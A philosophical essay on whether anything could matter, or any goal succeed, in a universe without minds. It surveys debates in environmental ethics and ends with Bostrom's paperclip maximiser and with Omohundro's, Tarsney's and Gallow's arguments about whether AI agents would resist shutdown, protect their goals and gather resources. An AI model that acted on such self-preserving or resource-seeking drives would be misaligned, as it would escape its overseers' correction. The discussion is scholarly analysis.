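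In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn applies this to kicking dogs. Someone who says that kicking dogs would be all right if people felt differently about it is judging the kicking by those feelings. Most of us judge it, as we do cruelty in general, by the pain to the victim.

Some things stop mattering when people stop caring about them. A projectivist can accept, for example, that it wouldn't matter which fork we used for the fish if no one cared. The difference between forks and dogs lies in our attitudes, since only our concern about forks is *conditional* on somebody's minding. Someone's concern for a canyon could be of either kind, and she would have to think about canyons to find out which.

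A critic may feel that Blackburn has changed the subject. She wanted to know whether things would *really* matter, and he gave her a moral opinion. Blackburn denies that there is any further question to answer. But suppose there is one. The more generous value realists will answer it by saying that the canyon matters with or without people, and on Mackie's view adding people adds only valuing. Neither answer helps premise 2 much. (Realists who think that only experiences are good accept premise 2, but not because of premise 1.)

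### Lewis and Elliot on whose attitudes to use

McShane (2009), in *Environmental Ethics*, reports a complaint against both Callicott and Rolston. Both seem to say that to be valuable is to be actually valued by some valuer, which would mean that valuers could never be mistaken. To allow for mistakes, a theory has to include some account of the conditions in which people value things.

In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing, Lewis meant wanting to want it. An addict may want a drug and wish that he didn't, so he doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. People can be wrong about what is valuable because they may never have imagined it properly.

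A canyon can be something we would value on full acquaintance even if nobody ever thinks about it, just as the tomato in the dark cupboard is red even when nobody is looking. But Lewis's definition mentions "us", and the empty world contains none of us. Anyone who applies the definition to another world has to decide whether to use the dispositions of people there or of people here.

People invented the tonne, and there were no people in the Jurassic, yet we can use it to say correctly that some dinosaurs then weighed many tonnes. If people had defined the tonne as half as much, the dinosaurs would have been no lighter. We could treat value the same way by letting "valuable" mean valuable according to the dispositions we *actually* have, whichever world or time we are talking about. Philosophers call this *rigidifying* the definition. The comparison is imperfect, since a dinosaur's mass doesn't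 depend on what anyone is like, and projectivists deny that this is true of value. Still, it shows that a standard can apply where nobody who uses it exists.

Robert Elliot, an environmental philosopher in Queensland, used much the same device to defend wild nature. He had argued in *Intrinsic Value, Environmental Obligation and Naturalness* (1992) that wild nature has value in itself, partly because it is natural, and that this creates duties to preserve and restore it. Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, then considers four claims that seem to be out of reach for anyone who thinks value comes from attitudes:

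- Trilobites had value in themselves when they were alive.
- Long after all conscious organisms have died out, some complex life will remain, and it will have value in itself.
- If evolution had produced complex life but no consciousness, the world would still have had value in itself.
- If I had grown up without any green values, wild nature would still have had value in itself.

Elliot thinks he can make all four judgments. When he says that trilobites had value, he means that he approves of their having existed, or would if he thought about it. He needs some way of representing them to himself, but no causal contact with them. He says they had value then because they already had the features he responds to now. The same reasoning applies to life after the end of consciousness, and his own death in the meantime doesn't change how that life relates to his present attitudes. He evaluates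 the world where consciousness never evolved from the actual world, the only place he can evaluate anything from. He can also regard the outlook of a version of himself with no green values as corrupt, much as people regard some of their own past opinions.

This also gives Elliot an answer to Rolston. He distinguishes being valuable, which is a relation between a forest and a judge, from the properties that make the judge approve. Those properties, such as the forest's diversity, can belong to the forest alone. Elliot agrees with Rolston that value isn't a further ingredient of the trilobite, but he doesn't think environmentalists need it to be.

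Elliot accepts that a merely possible state of affairs has value only because he exists, but he denies that it would have had no value if he hadn't existed. These claims are consistent. The word "because" in the first claim refers to what makes his evaluation true, namely his actual attitudes. He can use those same attitudes to evaluate a world without him, even though nobody in that world has them.

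Robin Attfield and Andrew Belsey objected that Elliot shows how valuations made in our world could apply to worlds empty of valuers, but not how there could be values if no valuers had *ever* existed. Elliot answers that to imagine values without valuers is just to imagine a world that contains no valuers and that he values from ours. In a way this misses the point for realists, who want value that doesn't depend on any judge. But a defender of premise 1 can't share their complaint, because she has already agreed that value comes from minds. Elliot has shown her how to hold that view without accepting premise 2.

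### Two worlds and two sets of judges

One possible world contains a great canyon and no living thing. Another is full of paperclips and people who love paperclips for their own sake. We can judge each world by our own attitudes or by the attitudes of anyone who lives there.

| World | Judged by our attitudes | Judged by its inhabitants' attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world with a canyon | The canyon has value, if we care about canyons for their own sake | No verdict, because there are no inhabitants |
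| World of paperclip lovers | No value in the paperclips | The paperclips have great value |

(The table is only about the canyon and the paperclips. We might value the paperclip lovers' enjoyment and so think that their world is a good one on the whole.)

"No value" is the result of a judgement, like the one we made when we considered the paperclips and found nothing in them to care about for its own sake. "No verdict" means that nobody made a judgement, just as a student who never took an exam has no score rather than a score of zero. In symbols, let *v*(*j*, *w*) be the value that a judge *j* gives to a world *w*. To call the canyon world worthless is to say that *v* is zero. But if *j* has to live in *w*, and nobody lives there, then there is no *j* and *v* is undefined.

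Someone who holds on to local dependence can still say that nothing in the canyon world "has value", but only in the sense that a mountain nobody has named has no name. This doesn't show that the canyon world is poor or regrettable, or even that it is equal to a world of toxic mud, because calling them equal is also a value judgment.

This is a problem for the survival argument. Its defenders want to say that an empty universe would be terrible, or at least much worse than one with people in it. An empty universe has no inhabitants to judge it, so they have to judge it by the attitudes of people who exist now. This is reasonable, but then they can't object when someone who loves canyons also judges that universe from the present and finds something in it to value.

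### Whether our attitudes are an arbitrary standard

Rigidifying can look like a trick. If people had been different, they would have valued other things and fixed the word "valuable" to *those* attitudes just as confidently. This is why Lewis was unenthusiastic about the device. He imagined that people might have been disposed to value seasickness. If we rigidify, we can say that seasickness still wouldn't have been valuable, but those people would have used the word the same way we do and called it valuable. Lewis thought the device made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it.

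I think he was right about this worry, but it is separate from the one that rigidifying addresses. Rigidifying answers whether canyons would have been valuable if nobody had cared about them, but not why anyone should trust the attitudes she happens to have. Elliot gives a partial answer in a note, which says that only some attitudes count towards moral value. A person should be able to hold them with justified background beliefs and without faulty reasoning, they should survive critical reflection, and she should prefer to have them. These conditions allow some attitudes to be mistaken, though a sufficiently consistent lover of seasickness might meet them all.

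But the objection also applies to worlds with people in them. If our attitudes are too arbitrary to give the canyon value, they are also too arbitrary to give value to friendship or human survival. Anyone who argues that minds bring value into the world therefore can't rely on this objection.

Paperclip lovers would value things differently from us, and would regard our canyon as a waste of iron ore. According to Elliot, "valuable" refers partly to the speaker's own attitudes, so when they say that the canyon is worthless and we say that it isn't, neither side strictly contradicts the other. He compares this with one person who said yesterday that it was raining and another who says today that it isn't. Many people will find this hard to believe, because the two sides seem to disagree. Elliot can reply that their aims do conflict, since the canyon can't be both left alone and turned into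 paperclips.

Elliot also doubts that realism would help settle the matter. In his example, Jack believes in objective values, Jill doesn't, and they disagree about whether a rainforest has value in itself. Each can point out the rainforest's features, look for inconsistencies in the other's position and correct false beliefs. If all this fails, Jack thinks that one of them has missed a fact, and Jill thinks that their attitudes differ, but Jack's belief in objective values gives him no further argument to offer her. Elliot seems right about this, but it doesn't show that there is no objective fact about the rainforest's value, and he doesn't claim that it does.

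### Green on majorities, poison and gold

Karen Green (1996) argues in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* that theories like Elliot's are unstable. If things have value because people value them, the natural way to settle a dispute is to count votes or consult the market. Suppose a developer wants to demolish an old fresco to build flats. If the fresco has worth because people value it, there is little to do except find out how much they value it. Green makes the same point with colour. We say that ripe tomatoes are red because most people see them that way, even though some colour-blind people can't tell red from green. If value works like colour, and most people see a ditch full of leeches where a few see a great wild river, there is no great wild river to save.

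In her view, appealing to past and future judges makes the problem worse. A subjectivist says an empty world can have value because somebody at another time values it. But if the judgments of people at other times count, so do the judgments of those who disagree. Most people in the past may not have valued wilderness, and millions in the future may not either, in which case wilderness has no value on balance.

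This would be a serious problem for a view that added up everybody's attitudes, but Elliot says explicitly that the number of people who value a thing doesn't settle its value, because each person judges by her own attitudes. Blackburn's point applies here too. "If most people stopped caring about wilderness, it would stop being valuable" is itself an evaluation, and an environmentalist whose concern is for the wilderness will reject it. Green's objection is more damaging to theories based on what "we" are disposed to value, such as Lewis's, because their defenders have to say who belongs to "us" and what happens when we differ.

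Green also argues that theories about the status of value affect practice. People who disagree about what is poisonous think someone is wrong, and they want competent authorities to control the supply of poisons. But when people disagree about what is funny, they don't think anyone is mistaken, and they leave comedy to the market. So if people came to think environmental value was like comedy, they would presumably stop regulating the environment.

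Green may be right about how people would react. But regulation seems to depend more on what is at stake than on whether there are objective facts. Governments strictly regulate which side of the road people drive on, though no objective fact makes either side correct. Green herself makes an exception for cruel or racist comedy because it does harm.

Her last example compares gold with living things. People often value gold for its own sake, but it would be perverse to say that gold is worth more than lead in a universe without people. Yet she finds it quite plausible that a planet with unconscious life is worth more than a barren rock, even in a universe where consciousness never evolved. She takes this difference to count against subjectivism, which seems to treat both cases alike.

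Elliot can accept both of her judgements, since the one about the living planet is nearly the same as his own claim about evolution without consciousness. He can also explain the difference between the cases. Most people's liking for gold is conditional, like their concern about forks. They wouldn't mind whether gold existed if nobody were there to enjoy its shine. Their concern for a living planet may not be conditional in this way. The projectivist can therefore distinguish the two cases without assigning them different kinds of value, which is an advantage of the account.

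Green suggests that beautiful rock formations have value only relative to creatures who can appreciate beauty, while healthy ecosystems have value independently. She would probably group the canyon in the table with the gold. Someone who agrees with her can replace the canyon with a swamp without changing the "no verdict" cell.

### What it means to project meaning onto a mindless universe

An attitude towards an empty world can affect what people do while they are alive. The woman who planted the oak acted on a wish about a time after her death. Whether she gains anything when the wish comes true is a separate question. Similarly, the survivor in the last man case has to decide whether to destroy what is left of nature, and an attitude towards a world without people might affect that decision. Approving of the canyon may still seem idle, because no one will approve of it once the last judge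 has died. Earlier approval won't do anything for the canyon then, but it was never supposed to.

A person who exists now can coherently project value onto a mindless universe by caring about something in it, whether or not anyone will be there to care. She doesn't have to imagine a hidden spectator who enjoys the view, or suppose that her caring leaves something in the rocks that outlasts her. If someone uses "projecting meaning" to mean leaving something behind in this way, the idea is confused.

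Nothing in a mindless universe has an aim, because an aim needs someone to hold it, and nobody there is living a meaningful life. Premise 2 is correct to that extent, but it adds little to the claim that the universe is mindless. The canyon could still fulfil an aim someone once had. If people had spent their lives protecting it, its survival could be part of what made those lives meaningful.

People don't have to care about canyons. Someone who cares only about experiences and relationships can consider, now, a universe with no one in it and judge that it contains nothing worth having. She would then agree with premise 2, but her reason wouldn't come from premise 1, and she would have to defend her judgement against people who have considered the same universe and disagree.

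## Thought experiments about worlds without minds

People who disagree about whether a universe without minds could contain anything of value usually describe one and ask others to judge it. Such a universe contains no aims or meaningful lives, so these thought experiments are about whether anything in it could be good or bad. Premise 2 supports the survival argument only if nothing there could be good or bad, because otherwise something that mattered might remain after the last mind had gone.

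### Moore's beautiful world and his heap of filth

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered the lasting things that people judge to be good, other than the qualities of human beings. He thought that on reflection none of them is good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. For example, he wrote that no one would think it rational to try to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

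Sidgwick acknowledged that someone might devote himself to making beautiful things without considering who would look at them, or care more about the growth of knowledge than about any particular person's having it. But he expected people who saw the alternatives clearly to agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they lead to happiness or to the perfection of human life. On this view, the woman who planted the oak would be mistaken to go on wanting the tree after learning that nobody would ever be around to benefit from it.

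In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that he considered it rational to aim at producing beauty even if no human being could ever contemplate it. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds. The first is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, the sea, trees, sunsets, stars and a moon, all in such proportion that nothing jars. The second is the ugliest imaginable, "simply one heap of filth", containing everything that disgusts us and no redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or hate the second. Moore still couldn't help thinking that it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

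He needs very little from the reader. He admits that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, and that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would come first. It is enough for him if someone who could achieve nothing better would have *some* reason to choose the beautiful world. If premise 2 were true in the sense that matters, the two worlds would tie. Someone might say that the ugly world is bad and the beautiful one merely neutral, but this wouldn't rescue the premise, because a heap of filth would then be bad with nobody near it. (Moore excludes only human beings, but nothing on his list has a mind, so it is easy to exclude everyone else as well.)

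A defender of Sidgwick can explain the preference without accepting Moore's conclusion. The choice requires no sacrifice, and people who have to choose in such cases usually take the option with the nicer description. They also have no practice separating beauty from enjoyment, since every beautiful thing they have encountered was one that somebody could enjoy.

Moore became less confident. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he partly agrees with Sidgwick, calling the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) traces how Moore then gave up even this small value. In *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that it seems nothing can be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he said that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some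 experience.

This is awkward for Moore's method as well as his conclusion. He thought we could find out whether something has value in itself by imagining it existing quite alone and considering whether its existence would be good. He reported one intuition about unseen beauty in 1903 and the opposite one in 1912. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, but if a philosopher as careful as Moore could get both answers, a reader's first reaction to the two worlds isn't strong evidence for either.

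Another of Moore's cases may be more useful to a defender of premise 2. He imagines a universe containing only one person, who spends eternity enjoying what seem to be beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, though none of it is real. Moore thought this universe would be much worse than one where the scenery and the people existed, even if the person's experiences were the same. Part of the difference is that the other people are missing, but Moore thought the person's false beliefs also made the universe worse.

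If he was right, the state of things outside anyone's mind can affect how good a world is, even if those things would be worth nothing by themselves. A canyon might add nothing to an empty world but a great deal to one where somebody loves it. Someone who holds this view can accept premise 2 and still explain why people resist the idea that canyons don't matter, because canyons do matter in the only world those people know.

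### The last man and the last people

Moore's worlds contain nobody who could act. Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, introduced a case in which the last person alive after the end of civilisation spends his remaining time destroying all the animals and plants he can reach. Routley adds that the killing can be painless. He thinks that the man acts wrongly and that the main Western traditions in ethics give no grounds for saying so.

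Routley is arguing against the liberal principle that people should be able to do what they wish as long as they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man has no other people to harm, so if the principle is true, what he does is permissible. Routley says it isn't, and concludes that the principle is false.

People often cite the last man as an argument that nature has intrinsic value, meaning value in itself and not as a means to something else. Lamb points out that the original argument, if it works, shows only that the liberty principle has to go and that its replacement must include some environmental grounds for judging what people do. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, also notes that Routley didn't mention intrinsic value in 1973. Intrinsic value became central to the case only after he and Val Routley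 had developed their theory. Someone could therefore condemn the last man and reject the liberty principle while thinking that a world without minds is worth nothing.

In Routley's original version, the man kills animals, so the case isn't about a mindless world. A reader who objects on the animals' behalf has a reason to reject premise 2, which is about sapience, because deer and herons aren't sapient. But her objection doesn't extend to a world without feeling. The Routleys later described versions with no animals, and acknowledged that utilitarians who count only sentient creatures would have to reject those versions. Mathews (2010), in *Environmental Philosophy*, takes the argument to cover even vegetation, rocks and rivers. The verdict against the man probably gets weaker across these versions, since it is easier to be angry with someone who kills the last otters than with someone who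 poisons the last moss.

Perhaps readers are only judging the man. He seems to be destroying things for no good reason, and a person who does that is unpleasant whether or not the things are worth anything. Thomas Hill developed an explanation of this kind in a 1983 paper on ideals of human excellence. He thought that when it is hard to say why destroying a natural environment is wrong, we can ask what sort of person would do it, and that such a person may well lack humility.

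This need not be circular, because we can find fault with the man's character without assuming that the plants have value. People would also worry about someone who spent his evenings slashing lifelike dolls, although the dolls lose nothing, because in ordinary life somebody with that trait is likely to hurt people. The last man can't hurt anybody any more, but our reactions to men like him were formed in a world where they can.

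Routley had anticipated part of this reply and offered a second case. A large population knows it is the last, because radiation has made reproduction impossible. These people humanely exterminate every wild animal and the fish of the seas, farm all the arable land intensively, and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They may do this because they believe it is the way to salvation, to meet reasonable needs, or to keep busy so that they don't worry too much about extinction. Routley thinks they behave badly even though they believe they have the best of reasons.

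Later writers have tended to give the destroyers a suspect motive again. In a 1979 retelling, Callicott has the last generation destroy all life "in bitterness". Lamb criticises this because it removes the point of the second case. In The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment*, the last person makes extinction their purpose and kills every animal, plant and microbe they find.

The example of the last people avoids the objection about malice, but it is much less clear that they act wrongly. If they cut down the forests to feed themselves, many readers will want to know how hungry they are, and some will think they do nothing wrong. Lamb finds this useful, because anyone who still condemns them can judge that the value of what they destroy outweighs the use they get from it. But a reader who began unsure whether forests have such value will be just as unsure about the last people.

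A case with no wrongdoer would test this better. Suppose the last person dies peacefully, and a week later an asteroid sterilises the planet. If this still seems a pity, nobody's character can explain why. In 1974 Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, described a similar case, with works of art instead of living things. He supposed that all humans were certain to be destroyed next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would have a further cause for regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Benn said he couldn't prove this, and Lamb doubts that many people share the reaction.

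Don Mannison, a critic of the Routleys, asked what anyone could say to a person who didn't share their intuition. A survey would show how people tend to respond, but not that one response was right. Mannison himself thought that a world without valuers is for that reason a world without values. If he meant this as a definition, the Routleys have an answer. People already understand the word "value", and ordinary usage doesn't restrict it to worlds with valuers. A definition that adds this restriction is therefore a substantive claim, which people are free to reject.

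Preference utilitarianism offers another way to condemn the last man, based on the desires of people who are already dead. It holds that satisfying a desire is good whether or not the person who has it ever finds out. Elliot pointed out in 1978 that if Richard Routley wanted stands of mountain ash to exist in 2078, this theory gives some reason to value their existence then. The last man would then frustrate the wishes of everyone who had hoped that nature would outlast them. This explanation seems promising for someone who accepts premise 1, because all the value comes from desires that people really had.

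Oddly, though, the theory would give the last man no reason to stop if nobody had ever cared about trees or if most people had shared his tastes. Routley had made a similar complaint about economists, writing that the survival of the blue whale shouldn't depend on what people know or see on television.

Janna Thompson raised a different doubt. She supposed that intelligent visitors had caused the great extinction at the end of the Cretaceous by testing neutron bombs on Earth. After several million years new plants and animals had established themselves, and she thought it would be hard to argue that the world was any less valuable in the long run. By the same reasoning, the last people might do no wrong as long as they didn't destroy everything. Lamb finds this incredible, since it would permit almost any destruction that nature could eventually repair. They could both be right, because Lamb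 is talking about whether the visitors acted wrongly and Thompson is talking mostly about how the world turned out. Premise 2 is also about how the world turns out, but Thompson's argument doesn't support it, because she assumes that the later world had value even before there were people in it.

Lamb works out what the Routleys' verdicts imply about the source of value. If local dependence applies to times as well as worlds, a thing can be valuable only while somebody is there to value it. The wasteland would then be no worse than the living world the last man could have left behind, and a last man who did everything he could to protect the wilderness would have acted no better than one who destroyed it. Anyone who finds these conclusions unacceptable has to reject local dependence in this form.

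But the cases don't show that there could be value if nobody had ever valued anything, because real people, including Routley, Moore and their readers, are judging every case. Lamb suggests that a subjectivist can accept all the verdicts if she requires only that somebody in the actual world values the thing at some time. The Routleys went further and held that a merely possible valuer is enough. Mathews reports that critics found their argument strained, and the examples don't seem to require it. Lamb thinks the cases at least show many people that they already value parts of nature for their own sake. Those people have a reason to reject premise 2 that is consistent with premise 1.

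### The buried museums

In the LessWrong post *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, DataPacRat asks whether a universe containing only a paperclip maximiser would be better than a lifeless one. A thought experiment in the comments compares two planets without life or intelligence. Both look like unremarkable lumps of rock. One is solid rock, while the other has replicas of every museum and library on Earth hidden inside it, which nobody will ever find because nobody will bother to look that hard. The question is whether the second planet has more value.

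One commenter answered "Not by any non-negligible extent". They would choose the planet with the museums if everything else were equal, but the plain one if the museums cost five dollars. This is close to Moore's position in 1903. It is also a problem for premise 2, which implies that the museums are worth nothing. Refusing to pay five dollars for them doesn't show that, because the money could instead buy a sandwich for somebody who could enjoy it.

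Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter says that a universe with even a tiny amount of good life would be preferable to a lifeless one full of unseen beauty, but that a pretty lifeless universe might still be better than an ugly one. This view can differ from the five-dollar answer. Suppose a good life has value *m* and a beautiful lifeless planet has a much smaller value *b*. If *b* is above zero and such values add up, then more than *m*/*b* such planets will outweigh the life. The commenter means something stricter, which philosophers call *lexical priority*. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word counts only if the first letters are the same. Beauty without life would decide between two universes only if they were equally good for living beings, so no number of planets could outweigh a life. Moore's word "negligible" is compatible with either ranking.

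The museums are a poor test of empty worlds in general. People build museums for visitors and write books for readers, so a library naturally seems nearly worthless when no one can ever use it. These are also replicas, so they lack the history that people often value in the originals. A forest doesn't exist for visitors, so someone could care about it and still be indifferent to the buried library.

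The planets are lifeless, but the universe around them apparently isn't, since saying that nobody will bother to look implies that somebody could. The case therefore shows what people think about things that no one sees, and a universe with no one in it might be different. One commenter who saw no extra value in the museums first assumed that nothing would ever take the whole universe apart, record its contents and so find the library.

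Another commenter suggests imagining something you want and then putting it so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents you from ever seeing or affecting it again. This removes the observer more thoroughly, but being out of reach doesn't by itself seem to cancel value. If a friend travelled that far on a ship, you would still want her to be happy. People who care about the friend but not the library are presumably responding to her having a mind, not to whether they can see her.

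One commenter in the discussion tentatively states something like premise 2 directly, answering that a timeline without minds "to do any caring" doesn't seem worth caring about. But a timeline is a whole history, and ours already has minds in it. Taken literally, the view applies to a universe where nobody ever existed, but not to one that people lived in and left. The oak could stand for three hundred years after the last human death and still belong to a timeline in which somebody had cared about it. To get premise 2, the commenter would have to apply the same judgement to each period of history separately. It is harder to see why anyone should, since people don't usually think that a painting stops mattering when the gallery is empty at night.

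### Whether an unseen world has a hidden observer

Moore forbids the reader to put a spectator in either of his worlds, but the reader still has to picture them, and it is hard to picture a landscape without a viewpoint. George Berkeley argued similarly in 1710 that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists unperceived, because whoever tries has the tree in mind. His argument fails logically, because a person can think about an empty world without being in it, just as a novelist can write that a house stood empty all winter without putting herself in the house.

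The psychological worry is more serious. Moore's list includes sunsets, but a sunset depends on where an observer stands. Without that viewpoint, there is only a moving boundary between the lit and dark halves of a planet. The ugly world contains what disgusts us, and filth disgusts people largely because it smells and might give them diseases. Readers who recoil from Moore's heap may therefore be reacting to the thought of standing next to it.

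The two worlds can also be described without a point of view. The first has folded rock, liquid water and organisms that contain chlorophyll, and the second has a great deal of decaying organic matter. Much of the difference in value between them then seems to disappear, which is some evidence that it came from an imagined observer. But a friendship described as a series of signals between two nervous systems doesn't sound worth having either, so a drab description may simply leave out what matters.

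Some philosophers explicitly appeal to a hypothetical observer. Nicholas Rescher held that an unseen sunset has aesthetic value because of its potential benefits, since anyone present could enjoy it. In 1973, Routley tentatively suggested a similar approach, extending the liberty principle to forbid acts that *would* harm other people if any were around. By 1980, the Routleys regarded this appeal to hypothetical visitors as a disguised belief in intrinsic value.

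Lamb objects that Rescher's view only extends human-centred ethics to possible worlds, and that it might require the last man to save far less than a belief in intrinsic value would. This seems right, because a possible visitor would enjoy the sunset but get nothing from a worm on the sea floor that she never noticed. Rescher's view also doesn't explain the verdict Moore wanted, because Moore stipulates that nobody could *possibly* visit either world.

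Cases about living things may depend less on a point of view. The Routleys thought that features such as diversity, naturalness, stability and integrity contribute to the value of natural things. A forest can be diverse without anyone looking at it, but it is less obvious that it can be picturesque. So if hidden observers are a problem, the last man who destroys only plants is a better test than Moore's scenery, although many people aren't sure what they think about that case.

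### Where value comes from and what can have it

Hyde, much like Callicott, distinguishes the source of value (where it comes from) from its locus (which things can have it). Both sides in these disputes sometimes argue as if settling the first question would also settle the second, but four of the views discussed so far cover every combination of answers to the two.

| | Something mindless can be valuable for its own sake | Nothing mindless can |
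|---|---|---|
| **Value is independent of minds' attitudes** | Moore in 1903 | Sidgwick |
| **Minds project value** | Callicott | The "timeline" view on LessWrong |

Sidgwick belongs in the top row because he thought some standards were valid for all minds, regardless of what anyone felt. The LessWrong commenter doesn't state a theory of value, but the emphasis on caring suggests the bottom row. Callicott fits his place only for worlds that contain valuers, because he said nothing would be valuable without valuing subjects. Elliot would fit there even for worlds without valuers. The Routleys would object to the rows, since they held that value always depends on a possible valuer and never on an actual one.

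Moore's change of mind moved him from the left-hand column to the right, but he stayed in the top row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he wavered about the row in 1942, when he conceded that C. L. Stevenson's view, on which moral judgements express feelings, had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon returned to his earlier position and said he couldn't imagine why he had considered leaving it. But he had given up the view that unseen beauty has value thirty years before he wavered, while he still thought goodness was independent of what anybody felt. Premise 1, if true, puts its defender in the bottom row, but she still needs a separate argument to move from Callicott's column to the other one.

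## Goals that can be fulfilled with no mind left

According to premise 3, nearly every goal can succeed only if sapient minds continue to exist. But a goal can succeed in a world that nobody would call good, so someone who agrees with Sidgwick that an empty universe is worthless still has to ask whether anybody's goal could succeed there.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the paperclip maximiser to show that very intelligent machines need not share human motives. He thought a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team might build one by mistake when designing its goals. It would then turn the Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories. According to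 LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine on purpose and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, arouse little feeling.

The goal of making paperclips needs a mind that wants paperclips. It also needs a mind to carry out the work, perhaps for a very long time. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a superintelligence with almost any final goal and no serious rivals would have reason to send self-copying probes in all directions. It would keep gathering matter until the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach.

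An agent that aims to make as many paperclips as possible has a goal with no minds in it. Once it has used all the other matter within reach, its best last move may be to have the machines that did the work made into paperclips too, including the hardware it runs on. The universe would then contain no minds, and the goal would be fulfilled as fully as it could be.

### Whether an intelligent agent could have such a goal

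According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His main reason is that this skill can serve any goal, just as skill at planning routes can serve an ambulance driver or a burglar. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

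The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. It would be enough, he says, if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs inclined it to do. (Since the thesis is about intelligence, it leaves open whether the paperclip goal would be irrational in some fuller sense.)

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of intelligence from values. Classical decision theory treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables, and the paper objects that people have come to treat this as a fact about minds. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A frog, for example, is good at noticing small moving things because it eats flies.

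This seems right about frogs, but Bostrom had already said he would expect intelligent aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, because they would have evolved. The dispute is about agents that did not evolve. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis about them. It first claims that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, at least as impractical theoretical constructions. It then argues that if people can build machines with human-level intelligence, they can give them an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people could build directly or indirectly. Someone who thinks intelligence has to grow out of an organism's needs will reject the second step.

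The objection to premise 3 requires only an agent who reasons well and wants something that can exist without minds, not the whole orthogonality thesis. Evolution has already produced people who plant oaks and campaign for wildernesses they never expect to see. If the evolutionary argument is sound, such goals may be rare among intelligent agents, which would help support the words "nearly every", but they would still be possible.

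### Wishes that come true after death

People's wishes about what happens after their deaths can come true or fail. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts. Kafka died in 1924, and Brod published *The Trial* the following year. By then Kafka didn't want anything, but Brod had still done the opposite of what Kafka had wanted. If Brod had burned the papers, Kafka's wish would have come true. Such cases count against a reply that a defender of premise 3 might make, that no goal succeeds in the universe of paperclips because a goal ends when its holder does.

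Whether Kafka had this goal depends on facts about him when he made the request, but its success depends on what later happened to the manuscripts. A forecast works the same way. A woman who predicts that it will snow on Christmas Day but dies in June was right if it snows that day.

The word "satisfied" makes it easy to miss that a goal can be fulfilled with no mind left. We call a desire satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, but we also call a person satisfied when she is pleased about it. A dead person can't be pleased, and philosophers disagree about whether events after her death can be good or bad for her. Premise 3 doesn't depend on the answer, because it is about what the goal requires, not who benefits.

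The mathematical model in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also separates having a goal from achieving it. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite set of final outcomes. A *utility function* represents the agent's final goals by giving each outcome a number. If something destroys the agent along the way, the agent makes no more choices, and the probability of each outcome is fixed. But the function still ranks those outcomes. For a paperclip maximiser, ten million paperclips and no agent can score higher than ten paperclips and an agent.

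Cases in which a person changes her mind are harder. A woman who wanted to drive trains when she was nine, and is now a contented dentist, doesn't seem to have missed anything that matters. Her wish apparently lapsed when she stopped having it. If every goal lapsed like this, each would need someone who still held it at the time it was fulfilled.

Some goals do come with the condition "if I still want it then". A man who books a restaurant for Saturday probably doesn't want to eat there if he has lost his appetite. But a person who makes a will is planning for a time when she will have no wishes, so she can't mean it to apply only if she still wants it. Dying doesn't withdraw a goal the way changing one's mind does. Even the conditional goals lend little support to premise 3, because they require a particular person to go on wanting something. If the man dies on Friday, other people's survival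 won't help fulfil his goal.

### Why an agent would keep itself going

An agent with a goal that requires no minds may still have a good reason to stay in existence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless somebody deliberately counteracted these tendencies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would win no more games if someone unplugged it, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death.

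(The chess robot isn't a perfect parallel to the paperclip maximiser, because its goal requires opponents. They could presumably be other programs, so whether the goal has minds in its content depends on whether a good chess player has to have one.)

Tarsney's model supports part of this reasoning. He assumes that if an agent survives but does nothing, each outcome is as likely as if the agent had been destroyed. Survival therefore takes no options away and usually adds some, so an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

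Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that she is somewhat more likely than chance to keep her desires, to leave less to luck and to choose acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival. For any two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, and some possible desires favour dying, as when Sia's only goal is to kill herself.

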